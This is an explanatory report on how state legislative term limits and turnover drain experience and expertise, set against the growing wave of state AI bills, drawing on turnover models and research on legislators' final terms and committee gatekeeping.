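# Legislative turnover, lost expertise, and who fills the knowledge gap in AI policymaking

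## Term limits, turnover and the demand for knowledge about AI

A legislative term limit is a legal cap on how long a person may serve in a legislature or in one of its chambers. Sixteen US states limit terms in their own legislatures, but Congress has no term limits. Term limits are one cause of turnover, the share of a chamber's seats that pass to new members at an election. Members also leave because they lose, retire or run for another office. The exit rate is the share who leave at the end of a term for reasons other than a limit. Since the 1990s, political scientists have argued about what a legislature loses when experienced members leave and who gains influence as a result. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, because state legislators introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year.

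### What a legislator has to know

Subject knowledge is what a member knows about a policy field. For AI, this includes how developers train and test a system, how it tends to fail, and what a company can realistically measure before releasing it. Members can gain this knowledge before taking office, so a newly elected software engineer may well have more of it than a committee chair who has served for twenty years.

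Procedural knowledge is harder to acquire outside the legislature. It includes knowing how to word a definition so that a court reads it as intended, which committee is likely to block a bill, and when an agency head has avoided a question, as well as how to budget and bargain. Some members learn part of this on a city council or in a staff job, but most of it comes from serving in the legislature.

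Institutional memory is knowledge of why earlier legislators wrote laws as they did and how those laws worked. Members, staff and written records all hold it. In Colorado, for example, legislators passed a broad law in 2024 on AI systems that help make consequential decisions about people, such as whom to hire. They postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law built on notice and disclosure, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine. The new law dropped the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management programs. Members who sat through those sessions know which objections led to the original law's replacement and have a view on which were sound, but a member who arrives in January 2027, when the new law takes effect, has to learn this from the record or from somebody who was there.

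A legislature's ability to make up for what its members do not know depends partly on money and time. Legislative professionalism refers to a legislature's resources, which researchers usually measure by salary, session length and staff. Those resources are meant to provide legislative capacity, the ability to gather information, write laws and check how agencies carry them out. Some state legislatures are nearly as professional as Congress, while others remain citizen bodies that work much as they did in the nineteenth century. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every other year, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracking page run by the government relations firm MultiState.

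### The rules in the states

Voters in California, Colorado and Oklahoma adopted the first modern term limits for state legislators in 1990, according to OpenStax's *State Legislative Term Limits*. Eight more of the sixteen states that have limits today followed in 1992, and North Dakota became the latest in 2022. The other twelve are Arizona, Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, Maine, Michigan, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, Ohio and South Dakota. Voters in six more states approved limits, but legislatures repealed them in two states and courts struck them down in four, mostly on technical grounds. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, reports that limits now apply to 2,069 of 7,386 state legislative seats, or 28%.

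Ten of the sixteen states with term limits have consecutive limits. A member who reaches the limit may run for the other chamber immediately, or return to the same chamber after a break, usually two years. The other six states, California, Michigan, Missouri, Nevada, North Dakota and Oklahoma, have lifetime limits, under which a member who has served the maximum in a chamber can never serve in it again.

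States also differ in whether they limit service in each chamber or in total. Arizona allows eight years in each chamber, according to *State Legislative Term Limits*, a table by the advocacy group U.S. Term Limits. Louisiana allows twelve in each. Oklahoma instead caps total service at twelve years in a lifetime, according to *State and Local Government*, a textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida. Arkansas limits members to twelve consecutive years across both chambers but lets them start again after four years out.

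These details affect where knowledge ends up. An Arizona representative who moves to the senate after eight years takes much of their procedural knowledge along, so the legislature keeps that experience even though the house loses it. An Oklahoma member must leave for good after twelve years but may spend all twelve in the same chamber, four more than Arizona allows consecutively, so it is not obvious which rule is stricter. The calendar further complicates the comparison, since a Nevada legislator who serves twelve years in the lower chamber sits through only six regular sessions.

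In 2026, term limits prevented 219 state legislators from seeking re-election, or 3% of the 7,386 nationwide. Of these, 130 were members of lower chambers, who held about a tenth of the house seats on the ballot in states with limits, according to Ballotpedia's *Impact of term limits on state representative elections in 2026*. The other 89 were senators, who held about a quarter of the senate seats on the ballot in those states, according to Ballotpedia's *Impact of term limits on state senate elections in 2026*. The departures were unevenly distributed among states. Missouri's limits barred 32 of its 163 representatives from running again, and nine of the 17 senators whose seats were up. Michigan's limits barred 20 of its 38 senators but no representatives. North Dakota's limits will not remove anyone until 2030.

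In the early 1990s many states limited the terms of their members of Congress in the same measures that limited state legislators' terms. In *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995) the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that states could not limit congressional terms, because the Constitution sets qualifications of age, citizenship and residence for members of Congress and states may not add to them. The ruling did not affect limits on state legislators, since a state may set the terms of service in its own institutions. Limits on Congress would now require a constitutional amendment, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses before it goes to the states. In 1995 the House voted on an amendment that would have capped service at twelve years in each chamber, but it received only 227 of the 290 votes it needed.

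### The arguments for and against

The case for term limits is older than the Constitution. The Articles of Confederation let delegates serve no more than three years in any six, and George Mason thought periodic rotation essential to republican government. Supporters today argue that politicians who can stay indefinitely will spend much of their time trying to keep their seats. Incumbents are also very hard to vote out. Ballotpedia found that between 1972 and 2014 they won at least 90% of the time in state legislative elections in every year except 1974, when they won 88%. A term limit opens a seat on a known date, and people who would never challenge an incumbent may run for it. Supporters add that lobbyists cultivate senior members over many years, and that these relationships are worth less to both sides when the member has to leave by a set date. The gain in competition is easy to overstate,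 though, because a new member is quite likely to share the old one's politics. Of the 271 seats that term limits opened in 2018, only 35 changed parties.

Opponents of term limits argue that voters can already remove long-serving members they dislike, and that a person who has proved fit for an office should not be shut out of it, an objection Rufus King raised at the Constitutional Convention in 1787. Their stronger argument is that term limits waste expertise. Legislators learn by handling budgets, losing amendments and watching their own laws go wrong. Term limits remove the members who have learned the most along with those who have learned the least, and their successors have to start over. Agency officials, staff and lobbyists face no such limits, so opponents expect them to gain influence, even though supporters hoped to weaken the lobbyists. Term limits also create a final-term effect,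 in which members behave differently because they know they cannot run again. This effect is distinct from inexperience, since members in their last permitted term are often among the most experienced in the chamber, and a study that does not separate the two can attribute the effects of one to the other.

The strength of the expertise argument depends on which bills a legislature is considering. If most resemble last year's, a new legislator can rely on precedent. But there are a great many AI bills, and most lack precedents.

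### AI bills and AI laws

MultiState found fewer than 200 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). Only 46 states hold regular sessions in even years. The total averages about 35 bills for each of the 45 states, and many state sessions last only a few months.

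Laws have grown more slowly than bills. MultiState counted 99 AI laws for 2024 and about 145 for 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives the NYU Center on Technology Policy's count for 2025 as 159. By July 1, 2026, the center had counted 109 new laws in 29 states, down from 121 in 39 states at the same point a year earlier. Brennen, the center's director, thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The full-year total for 2026 will be higher. California had enacted no AI laws by July but has since passed several on chatbots and digital replicas, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association.

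Other counts seem to contradict these totals. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), who work for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, counted just 210 bills in 42 states for 2025 in *The State of State AI*. They looked for bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI, and left out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and measures on elections, housing, agriculture, public education and workforce training. MultiState, which tracks legislation for hundreds of clients with different interests, includes nearly everything, even study committees, budget items, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. The choice of topics is enough to produce a gap of this size. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026) lists 223 bills in a single category, government's own use and oversight of AI, which is more than Gluck and colleagues counted in total.

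The date of the count matters as well. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), last updated on November 21, listed 1,136 bills and 136 laws, and both figures rose before the year ended. The effect is far larger in winter. LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026) counted a little over 150 bills in 19 states on January 13, about a tenth of MultiState's count two months later. Annual totals also include some proposals from earlier years. Unfinished 2025 bills carried over in 23 of the 44 states that entered the second year of a two-year session in 2026, while sponsors in the other 21 had to reintroduce them.

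David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, cited 1,200 state bills to argue that fifty states were going in fifty directions and that a federal standard should override them. Hayden (2026) responded in *Patchwork or Consensus?* by examining the bills that had become law. Of 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025, only 33 put specific duties on the companies that develop AI or the organizations that deploy it, and those came from twelve states. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* found a similar pattern. Of 144 laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 bound only public bodies, 27 required nothing of anyone, and the remaining 28 placed mandates on private developers or deployers.

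The headline numbers are a fairly good measure of how broadly legislatures need knowledge about AI, but they overstate how deep that knowledge must be. Writing a law against sexual deepfakes takes ordinary skill in criminal drafting. The few dozen laws that specify how companies must build or test a system require much more expertise. So do the failed bills of that kind, because rejecting a bad bill for the right reasons takes as much understanding as improving a good one.

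### What the bills ask

AI safety laws have to define which models they cover. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, target "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones, and identify them by whether training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Both also set a test of developer size. California's is annual revenue above $500 million, while the New York bill as first passed used $100 million in computing costs, Gluck and colleagues note; the governor later signed an amended version much closer to California's. Companies can calculate whether a model meets the computing threshold, but legislators care about what the model can do, and the threshold is only a proxy for that. Because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computing, the number will have to be revisited, and it will help if someone involved remembers why it was chosen.

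Even everyday products are hard to define in law. Maine's 2025 chatbot law covers software that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which, read literally, includes a bank's customer service assistant. California's law on companion chatbots is narrower, covering systems that simulate human interaction, sustain a conversation and address a user's social needs. New York's also mentions remembering earlier exchanges and asking unprompted questions about emotions. Legislators need some idea of how the products work to see which ones each definition covers. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own, will be even harder to write laws for. Gluck and colleagues warn that the risk assessments common in current laws may not work well for agents, because an agent acts through many separate decisions and the source of a harm is difficult to trace.

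Legislators also have to judge other people's claims about what is possible. California's AB 412 would require developers to keep databases of all the copyrighted material in their training data. Engine, which speaks for startups, has told the state's legislators that startups could not do this, technically or financially. Engine has an obvious interest in the answer, though it may still be right. A legislator who knows how companies assemble training data can question the claim in a hearing, but others will have to ask someone else.

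## How a limit on service changes the experience in a chamber

The number of legislators who can question a witness from their own knowledge depends partly on how long members stay in office. A term limit shortens that time, but the size of the reduction depends on more than the length of the limit. Many members would have left before reaching the limit anyway, and it may also change when the others decide to leave.

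### A worked example

In this example, every seat in a chamber comes up for election every two years. For simplicity, the exit rate per term, h, is the same for newcomers and veterans. A term limit then removes everyone who has served N terms. The numbers do not describe any particular state.

Let F be the share of members who are in their first term. A fraction 1 − h of each class survives to the next term, so second-term members make up F(1 − h) of the chamber, third-term members F(1 − h)^2, and so on up to the Nth term. Once the chamber has settled into a steady pattern these shares add up to one, and therefore

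F = h / (1 − (1 − h)^N)

Without a limit, (1 − h)^N goes to zero and F equals h. The table gives the results for two exit rates. Prior service means the years a member had completed in the chamber before the current term began.

| Exit rate per term | Limit | First-term members | Average prior service | Members with at least eight years of prior service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 20% | 8.0 years | 41% |
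| 20% | 8 years | 34% | 2.4 years | 0% |
| 20% | 12 years | 27% | 3.7 years | 20% |
| 10% | 8 years | 29% | 2.7 years | 0% |
| 10% | 12 years | 21% | 4.4 years | 27% |

At an exit rate of 20%, an eight-year limit raises the share of newcomers from a fifth to a third. Average experience changes far more, falling by over two-thirds, because the limit rules out long careers. The chamber then has to choose leaders who have not served long. John Arch became speaker of Nebraska's single-chamber legislature in January 2023, halfway through the eight years the state's limit allowed. Leaders in states with limits often have only a few years of experience when they take over, according to Mischiefs of Faction, a political science blog.

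The 20% rows are based on the assumption that a limit only sets the last possible departure date, but a limit may well also make members less likely to leave before then. A strong challenger who knows that a seat will open in four years has a reason to wait, which makes the incumbent safer until then, and an incumbent with a fixed end date may decide to stay until the limit. The last two rows use a 10% exit rate to show this effect. At that rate, the twelve-year chamber has about as many newcomers as the chamber with no limit and a 20% exit rate, though its average member still has only a little over half as much experience.

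### Longer careers, fewer veterans

There is some evidence that legislators in states with term limits stay in office longer on average and are more likely to serve all the time they are eligible for. Jordan Butcher and Aaron Kushner found this by following thousands of state legislators through their careers, as Mischiefs of Faction reports. By contrast, *Testing the Limit* (Butcher, 2020) lists a decline in career ambition among the main predictions scholars made before the limits took effect. Ending political careers was also a large part of why supporters wanted the limits.

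A chamber with term limits can have longer average careers but less experienced members. Butcher and Kushner measured how long legislators' careers last, not how much experience the sitting members have on a given day. In a chamber with no limit and an exit rate of 30%, the average career would last 6.7 years, and the average sitting member would have 4.7 years of prior service. In a chamber with an eight-year limit and an exit rate of 10%, the average career would be slightly longer, at 6.9 years, but the average sitting member would have only 2.7 years of prior service. The difference comes from a small number of very long careers. Somebody who serves for 24 years counts once in an average of careers but is a sitting member for twelve terms.

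The finding therefore weakens the claim that limits fill a chamber with beginners, but does little to weaken the claim that they remove its veterans. It also comes from a comparison between states, and those with limits may differ from the others in pay or session length, which affect how long legislators want to stay.

### What happened to turnover

Moncrief, Niemi and Powell (2004), in *Time, Term Limits, and Turnover*, compiled turnover figures for each legislative chamber in every state from the mid-1980s to 2002. They found that a long decline in turnover continued through the 1980s and stopped in the 1990s because of term limits. The effect depended on the length of the limit and on the other political opportunities open to legislators in the state. Redistricting, partisan swings, multi-member districts and legislative professionalism also helped to explain why some states had more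 turnover than others.

The data from Moncrief and colleagues end early, so much of what they observed was the immediate effect of new limits, which is a poor guide to the long-run effect. Only eleven of the sixteen states that limit terms today had limits in effect by 2002, and in six of those eleven the limits began in 2000 or later, according to the dates in Ballotpedia's *Nebraska Change State Legislative Term Limits from Two to Three Consecutive Terms*.

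In the worked example, suppose voters impose an eight-year limit on the chamber with no limit and a 20% exit rate, and earlier service does not count. Turnover stays at 20% for three elections. At the fourth, all remaining members who were in office when the limit took effect have to leave, and turnover jumps to 61%. It drops to 28% for the next three elections, then rises to 45% when the remaining members of the large class elected at the fourth election reach their own limit. It then gradually settles at 34%.

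Nebraska's term limit opened more than half the seats in its legislature in the mid-2000s, according to Mischiefs of Faction. Missouri may still be affected by a similar wave of departures. Its limits took effect in 2002, so unusually large classes could be expected to reach them every eight years, in 2010, 2018 and 2026. This may partly explain why the limits barred a fifth of Missouri's representatives from running again in 2026, a higher share than in any other lower chamber. An average over many years would hide this pattern, which makes it harder to pass on what members know because the people who could teach the newcomers leave together.

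The 2026 figures also allow a rough check on how many members stay until a limit removes them. In the lower chambers that voted that year, Ballotpedia's counts add up to 112 members barred from running again by eight-year limits, out of 828 seats (14%), and 18 barred by twelve-year limits, out of 433 seats (4%). The second figure rises to 6% without Michigan, where voters lengthened the limit in 2022 and no representative had yet reached it. In the worked example, an exit rate of 10% would put 21% of an eight-year chamber in its last permitted term. An exit rate of about 30% fits both groups of states much better. One election is weak evidence, because the number of members who reach a limit depends on how many first won office eight or twelve years before. Still, it suggests that many representatives leave their chamber well before the limit forces them to.

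This seems to contradict Butcher and Kushner, but members who leave one chamber do not necessarily leave the legislature. Moncrief and colleagues found a strong relationship between term limits and movement between chambers. A representative nearing the limit has a strong reason to run for the senate when a seat opens, even if that means giving up a term or two in the house. Such moves would count as exits from the house but lengthen the member's legislative career. If they are common enough, the house ends up with less experience than the legislature as a whole, and the senate receives people who are new to the chamber but have already handled several budgets.

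Congress has no term limits, but it still loses experienced members. Mitch McConnell, a senator since 1985, Dick Durbin, a senator since 1997, and Nancy Pelosi, a representative since 1987, all decided not to run again in 2026. Together they had served more than a century in those chambers. Don Bacon of Nebraska gave up his House seat after five terms. In the worked example, all four would be part of the ordinary exit rate. A chamber without limits can accumulate far more experience than one with limits, so it has more to lose when a single member retires. It also gets less warning, because in a state with limits, colleagues and staff know years ahead the latest date on which a committee chair can leave. They could use that time to prepare a successor, though the limit doesn't make them do so.

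### Changing the length of a limit

California and Michigan have tried to keep more experience in each chamber without giving up limits. Both states used to allow six years in the lower chamber and eight in the senate. California's voters in 2012 and Michigan's in 2022 replaced these limits with a total of twelve years, which a member may divide between the chambers or spend entirely in one. The change cut the longest possible career from fourteen years to twelve, but doubled the time a member could spend in the lower chamber.

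With an exit rate of 20%, replacing a three-term limit with a six-term limit cuts the long-run share of first-term members from 41% to 27% and raises average prior service from 1.7 years to 3.7. However, fewer new senators are likely to arrive with long experience in the house, because a representative who stays there for twelve years has no years of eligibility left for the senate.

The benefit of a longer limit also takes years to appear in full. The most direct measurement so far comes from Michigan, where representatives first elected in 2020 would have had to leave in 2026 under the old rule. Under the new rule, the limit removed nobody from the 110-seat house that year. In California, where the longer limit has been in effect for more time, six of the 80 Assembly members reached it in 2026. These counts show only that fewer members had to leave the lower chambers, not how many of those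 who could stay chose to do so.

Legislators in Nebraska and North Dakota proposed longer term limits for the November 2026 ballot. Both proposals would have changed the existing limits without abolishing them (CSG Midwest, *Capital Closeup*, 2025).

Nebraska allows two consecutive four-year terms, after which a senator must stay out for four years. Senators approved a proposal to allow a third consecutive term by 39 votes to 10, with 30 needed, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Potential third term for state senators approved*. Its sponsor, Robert Dover, complained that senators have to leave just as they are getting used to the job. Civic Nebraska, a nonprofit, argued that constant turnover leaves institutional knowledge with lobbyists and unelected staff. The Nebraska Bankers Association and the Nebraska Chamber of Commerce also supported the proposal, while the Nebraska State Grange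 opposed it. Voters had rejected the same change in 2012, by 65% to 35%. They voted on it again on November 3, 2026, and *2026 Nebraska General Election Results* (Hense, 2026) listed the result as still pending that night.

The legislative races on the same ballot allow a rough estimate of what a third term would change. Leaving aside one special election, 24 senators were finishing their terms. The limit barred ten from running, two others retired and two lost, so new members took 14 seats. Of the 14 senators eligible to run again, four left, an exit rate of 29% per four-year term. At that rate, the formula gives a first-term share of 58% under a two-term limit, which matches the election result of 14 in 24. A three-term limit would lower the share to 45% if members continued to leave at the same rate.

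One of the 14, Patty Pansing Brooks, had been a state senator before. Nebraska limits only consecutive service, so legislators can return after a compulsory break, but few do. By 2025, only six had returned since the limit took effect in 2006, according to Ballotpedia (2025). The limit therefore affects experience in the chamber almost as much as a lifetime limit would.

The term limits that North Dakota's voters adopted in 2022 allow legislators eight years in each chamber. Legislators wanted to ask voters to allow up to 16 years in either chamber and to stop counting partial terms. *North Dakota Supreme Court tosses ballot measure, finding term limits proposal unconstitutional* (Dalrymple and Achterling, 2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court unanimously ordered the question off the ballot on June 25, 2026. The court held that the proposal violated a clause in the 2022 measure that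 forbids the legislature to propose any constitutional amendment on term limits. The legislature's attorney had argued that the challenge came too early because voters had not yet considered the proposal. The chief sponsor, Senator Michael Dwyer, thought the legislature's general power to put amendments on the ballot might be enough to allow it.

Two members of the committee that had sponsored the 2022 measure brought the case, and U.S. Term Limits paid for it. The clause restricts only the legislature, so citizens could still try to change the limits by petition.

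## Whether term limits make legislators less informed and less productive

A chamber with fewer veteran legislators does worse work only if veterans are better at the job, which is hard to show. Legislatures with term limits could perform badly for three reasons: their members may be too new to have learned how to legislate, the final-term effect may lead departing members to do less, or limits may change who runs for office. The cause matters because training and good staff can make up for some inexperience but will not give departing members a reason to attend.

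### Who gets elected

In 2002 four political scientists surveyed every state legislator in the country, and about 3,000, or 40%, replied. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) found that limits had almost no effect on the kinds of people who won office. Powell, one of the four, gave the details to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Lynda W. Powell* (2019). Newcomers in states with limits did not differ from newcomers elsewhere in education, income, age, race, gender, occupation or ideology. They were more likely to have held elected office before and just as interested in a political career, so they were not the citizen-legislators that supporters of limits had hoped for.

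California's records also show that many new members were experienced politicians. *Adapting to Term Limits* (Cain and Kousser 2004) found that the share of new legislators who came from local office rose from 52% in the 1980s to 64% in the 1990s, while the share who had worked as legislative staff fell from 40% to 16%. Former council members have probably handled a budget and chaired a meeting, but what former staff members learn from watching bills fail in committee is closer to what a new legislator needs to know.

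Party is a possible exception. *Out with the Old, In with the Republicans* follows turnover for over 20 years and finds that limits reversed party majorities in state legislatures, mainly to the benefit of Republicans. This can be consistent with the survey. If newcomers everywhere leaned further toward one party than the veterans did, limits could change a chamber's majority simply by replacing the veterans sooner. The reversals complicate before-and-after comparisons, because a legislature may treat bills differently under a new majority regardless of what its members know.

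### What members say about their work

The survey also asked members how much time they spent on various tasks. Powell explains the comparison using a question from the 1995 version, which she ran with John Carey and Richard Niemi. The question asked about securing money and projects for the member's district, on a scale from 1 ("a great deal") to 5 ("hardly any"). The researchers divided members into veterans and newcomers, in states with and without term limits, and adjusted for party, chamber, district size and other characteristics.

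Veterans in states without term limits were the baseline. Newcomers in those states scored 0.17 points lower, meaning that they spent more time on the task. In states with limits, veterans scored 0.25 points above the baseline and newcomers 0.31, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. Lost experience cannot explain why both groups spent less time on the task, because limits did not remove anyone until 1996. Either members had adjusted in advance to a shorter career, or their states differed from the others to begin with.

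By 2002 the researchers could distinguish chambers where term limits were already removing members from those where limits had been adopted but had not yet removed anyone. Members in chambers with limits reported spending less time keeping in touch with constituents, helping them with individual problems, and working on district projects. The differences were largest where removals had begun. Members spent the same amount of time campaigning and fundraising with or without limits. Carey and colleagues call this pattern a "Burkean shift", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who held that representatives should use their own judgment instead of following their constituents' wishes.

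Answers like these show how members see their priorities and whether groups differ in this, but not how many hours anyone worked. A legislator whose voters have just adopted term limits to curb careerism may not want to admit to spending much time on favors for the district. The 60% who did not reply may also differ from those who did. Asking members how well they understand their bills would be even less reliable, since newcomers to a subject may not know what they are missing.

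Wright's *Do Term Limits Limit Representation?* tested whether the Burkean shift appears in policy as well as in survey answers. According to Niemi and Rulison's 2011 research review, *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, Wright found no evidence in voting records that members in states with term limits represented their districts less well. Members can spend less time on their constituents and still vote much as those constituents would like.

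### The last permitted term

Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall used official records instead of surveys to study what legislators do when they can no longer run for reelection. SIEPR's *State elections, policy choices, and accountability*, a Stanford policy brief, reports their main result that state legislators are more visibly active when they must face voters again. The data cover more than 780,000 bills, over 16 million individual votes and roughly 6,200 legislators. They come from the lower chambers of 14 states with term limits and from the senates of Arizona and Maine. The study excludes Nebraska because its two-term limit is too short for the method, and most other senates because their staggered elections make comparison difficult.

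Fouirnaies and Hall compare each legislator's last permitted term with the same legislator's earlier terms. They then subtract the change over the same period among colleagues who could still run. Suppose a member sponsors 28 bills in her third term and 27 in her last, while her colleagues' average rises from 25 to 26. The estimated effect is a fall of two bills, one that she dropped and one that she would otherwise have been expected to add. Written as an equation, the model is

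productivity = β × (last permitted term) + legislator effect + chamber-and-term effect + error

The legislator effect controls for whatever is constant about a person, such as talent or background. The chamber-and-term effect controls for whatever affects everyone in a chamber at once, such as a recession or a change of majority. With both controlled for, β is the effect of being barred from re-election.

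The productivity index combines the number of bills a member sponsors, the share of floor votes the member takes part in, and a committee score that gives one point for each ordinary seat, two for a vice chair's post and three for a chair's. In a member's last permitted term, the index falls by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a measure of how much legislators typically differ from one another.

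| Measure | Average | Change in the last permitted term |
|---|---|---|
| Floor votes missed | about 10% | up 2.7 percentage points |
| Bills sponsored | 27 | down 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Committee score | 3.8 | down about 0.3 |

Inexperience cannot explain the drop in output, because members in their last permitted term have served longer than ever before. If only knowledge mattered, their output should hold steady or rise. A change in who runs for office cannot explain the drop either, because the study compares the same person across terms. The study therefore isolates the effect of being in a final term, so it provides almost no evidence of what a chamber loses when its experts leave.

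The comparison may make departing members' records look worse than they are, because the colleagues who can still run are more junior and may be improving quickly. Fouirnaies and Hall reran the analysis with several adjustments for seniority, and the effect shrank somewhat in two versions but did not disappear. It was much larger when they compared departing members with equally senior legislators in New York and Texas, which have no term limits. The committee results also call for some caution, because party leaders assign the seats and may prefer members with elections ahead. Such a preference would not explain the attendance results as easily.

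The decline was steeper under lifetime limits than under consecutive ones, and steeper in legislatures with higher pay, where members lose more income when they leave. Both patterns fit the explanation that members respond to re-election incentives. Many members who had reached their limit still had another election to consider. Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* cites a count in which 50% to 69% of California Assembly members who reached their limit ran for another office. The full effect of having no future election is therefore probably larger than the estimate.

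For a whole chamber, though, the effect on output is small. In lower chambers with eight-year limits, term limits barred roughly 14% of members from running again in 2026. If each of them sponsored 6% fewer bills and everyone else sponsored as many as before, the total would fall by less than 1%. Some departing members may use the time they save to look for their next job, and others may use it to read bills more carefully, which none of the three measures would detect. Fouirnaies and Hall found no systematic shift to the left or right in final-term voting.

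### Committees under new chairs

Counting bills is a poor way to measure expertise, because introducing a bill takes little of it, while stopping a bad one usually takes more. Cain and Kousser studied how often committees stopped bills in California, where term limits began to remove Assembly members in 1996. They took a random sample of 1,888 bills that went to the judiciary, natural resources, labor and education committees in two legislative sessions before limits and two after, matched so that each pair had similar party control. The committees stopped 23.8% of the bills they received before limits and 16.5% afterward.

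Cain and Kousser considered two explanations. Inexperienced members may fail to recognize a bad bill, or members who will soon leave may recognize it but let it through because they want to stay on good terms with its author and will not have to live with the results. Comparing California's two chambers could help distinguish these explanations. Most new Assembly members had little experience of state government but could serve up to 14 years in the legislature. Many senators had already served in the Assembly and had less time left. Inexperience should therefore have weakened committees more in the Assembly, while short time horizons should have weakened them more in the Senate.

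| Committee | Bills from | Stopped before limits | Stopped after limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Assembly | 36.3% | 23.3% |
| Assembly | Senate | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Senate | Senate | 28.9% | 23.3% |
| Senate | Assembly | 13.0% | 6.3% |

Cain and Kousser conclude that inexperience was the main cause, with deference to colleagues playing a smaller part. Each chamber's treatment of its own bills supports this conclusion, since the Assembly's rate fell by 13 points and the Senate's by less than six. But inexperience doesn't easily explain the last row of the table. Experienced senators stopped only half as large a share of the Assembly's bills as before, even though those bills had been through weaker screening. Senators seem to have preferred rewriting bills to rejecting them. They amended far more of the Assembly's bills than they used to, and the share of Assembly bills whose entire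 contents were replaced late in the process nearly doubled, from 3.1% of those introduced in 1993–94 to 5.8% in 1997–98.

Better drafting is unlikely to explain the lower rejection rate, since authors changed 57% of these bills at some point, up from 46%, and floor amendments also became more common. A bigger difficulty is that the figures cannot separate the loss of experienced members from the loss of experienced advisers. Committees lost both within a few years of each other, because the measure that created California's limits also forced the legislature to cut its budget, and the cuts fell heavily on its nonpartisan experts.

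The Assembly Judiciary Committee stopped 36% of the sampled bills in 1979–80 under Jack Fenton, who was in his eighth term in the Assembly. In 1997–98, under Martha Escutia, it stopped 15%. Escutia had served two terms but had never previously sat on the committee. She was an attorney, so she presumably knew the subject well, but she may have lacked a sense of which bills tend to cause trouble and how to stop them without making enemies. One committee can't establish this, but it is a reminder that a legislator can know a subject well and still lack procedural knowledge.

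Other measures of performance hardly changed. Assembly members who first won office in 1996 got slightly more than half of their bills through both chambers in their early terms, about the same as those who had arrived in 1986. A formal training program for new members did not change that rate, although members who took it wrote shorter bills. In their third and last allowed term, the 1996 group's success rate fell more sharply than the 1986 group's had. That could be a final-term effect, or members may have been saving their most controversial bills for the end.

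California's laws also became broader and more complex after term limits, contrary to the prediction that amateurs would write simple ones. Research on six states, four with term limits, suggests that California was unusual. Laws became less complex in the other three states with limits, where legislatures were less professional. The most likely explanation is that California still had enough staff, and enough new members with experience in local government, to draft complicated laws. Complexity is a doubtful sign of quality, however, since a long and intricate bill may just be badly organized.

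Kousser's book extended the work on performance by comparing states with and without term limits, including their legislatures' ability to produce new policies and stand up to the governor. Twenty years later, his slides *Legislatures Under Stress* (Kousser 2025) list the makeup of legislatures, career ambitions and the scope of legislation among the things that limits left mostly unchanged. They list experience, expertise and policy innovation among the things that changed.

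### Knowing the other members

New legislators also have to learn which colleagues' promises they can trust, which takes longer than learning the rules of debate from a handbook. One California assemblywoman told Cain and Kousser that nobody had warned her that colleagues might demand an amendment to her bill, get it, and vote against the bill anyway.

Marjorie Sarbaugh-Thompson and colleagues interviewed legislators in Michigan, where newcomers made up 60% of the lower chamber after the 1998 election. In *Democracy Among Strangers*, they examined how term limits affect relationships between members. Political scientists now commonly list weaker relationships across party lines among the drawbacks of limits. When Powell interviewed legislators in 2015 about how they reach agreement on difficult issues, members told her that limits left them less time to build the personal relationships that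 make agreement easier.

Michigan has short limits and high turnover, so the damage may well be smaller in a state that allows twelve years in each chamber. Relationships between members are only partly a matter of expertise. A member who trusts a colleague in the other party can quickly find out which objections to a bill are serious, but the same friendship might protect a weak bill. A committee consultant in California thought term limits had made members friendlier with each other, and that this was why nobody wanted to kill anyone else's bills.

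### The case that little was lost

Around 2001, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that experience had shown the critics' fears to be "unwarranted". It reported that new members asked agency officials tougher questions than their predecessors had and demanded better performance. It also said that losing veterans had made legislatures more energetic, that leadership posts now went to people on merit instead of seniority, and that the quality of legislation had improved.

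Cato's argument about questions is plausible, because a member who has funded the same program for 15 years has some reason not to find fault with it and a newcomer has none. But Cato offers no count of questions or hearings to support the claim, and California's records of audits and requests for information suggest the opposite. Some of Cato's other figures do not support its conclusions. It notes that the share of California legislators who described themselves as full-time fell from 36% in 1986 to 3.4% in 1995, but the state's limits had not removed anyone by then. It also reports a 42% rise in the number of women in Michigan's lower chamber but does not compare Michigan with states that had no limits. In California, women's share of legislative seats grew from 19% to 29% between 1990 and 2000, but their share of the state's seats in the US House, which has no limits, grew more, from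 7% to 31%.

Cato also suggested that limits encourage smaller government. Erler tested this in *Term Limits and Economic Policy Choices*, using fiscal data from 48 states between 1977 and 2001, and found that limits increased spending per person while lowering average tax rates. This counts against Cato's prediction, but it doesn't show that legislators understood the budget less well. The increase could mean that newcomers cannot control a budget, as opponents of limits might argue, but it could equally reflect members who expect to be gone when the costs come due, or who want something to show voters before they run for another office. Higher spending is also not a mistake in itself.

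Niemi and Rulison, who had ten more years of research to draw on, found no clear evidence that term limits make laws better, as Cato claimed, or worse, as critics feared. They did find that term limits make the legislative process more chaotic. But researchers have had to rely on crude measures of quality, such as a bill's length and the number of code sections it changes, which would miss a badly chosen definition or an exemption that defeats the law's purpose.

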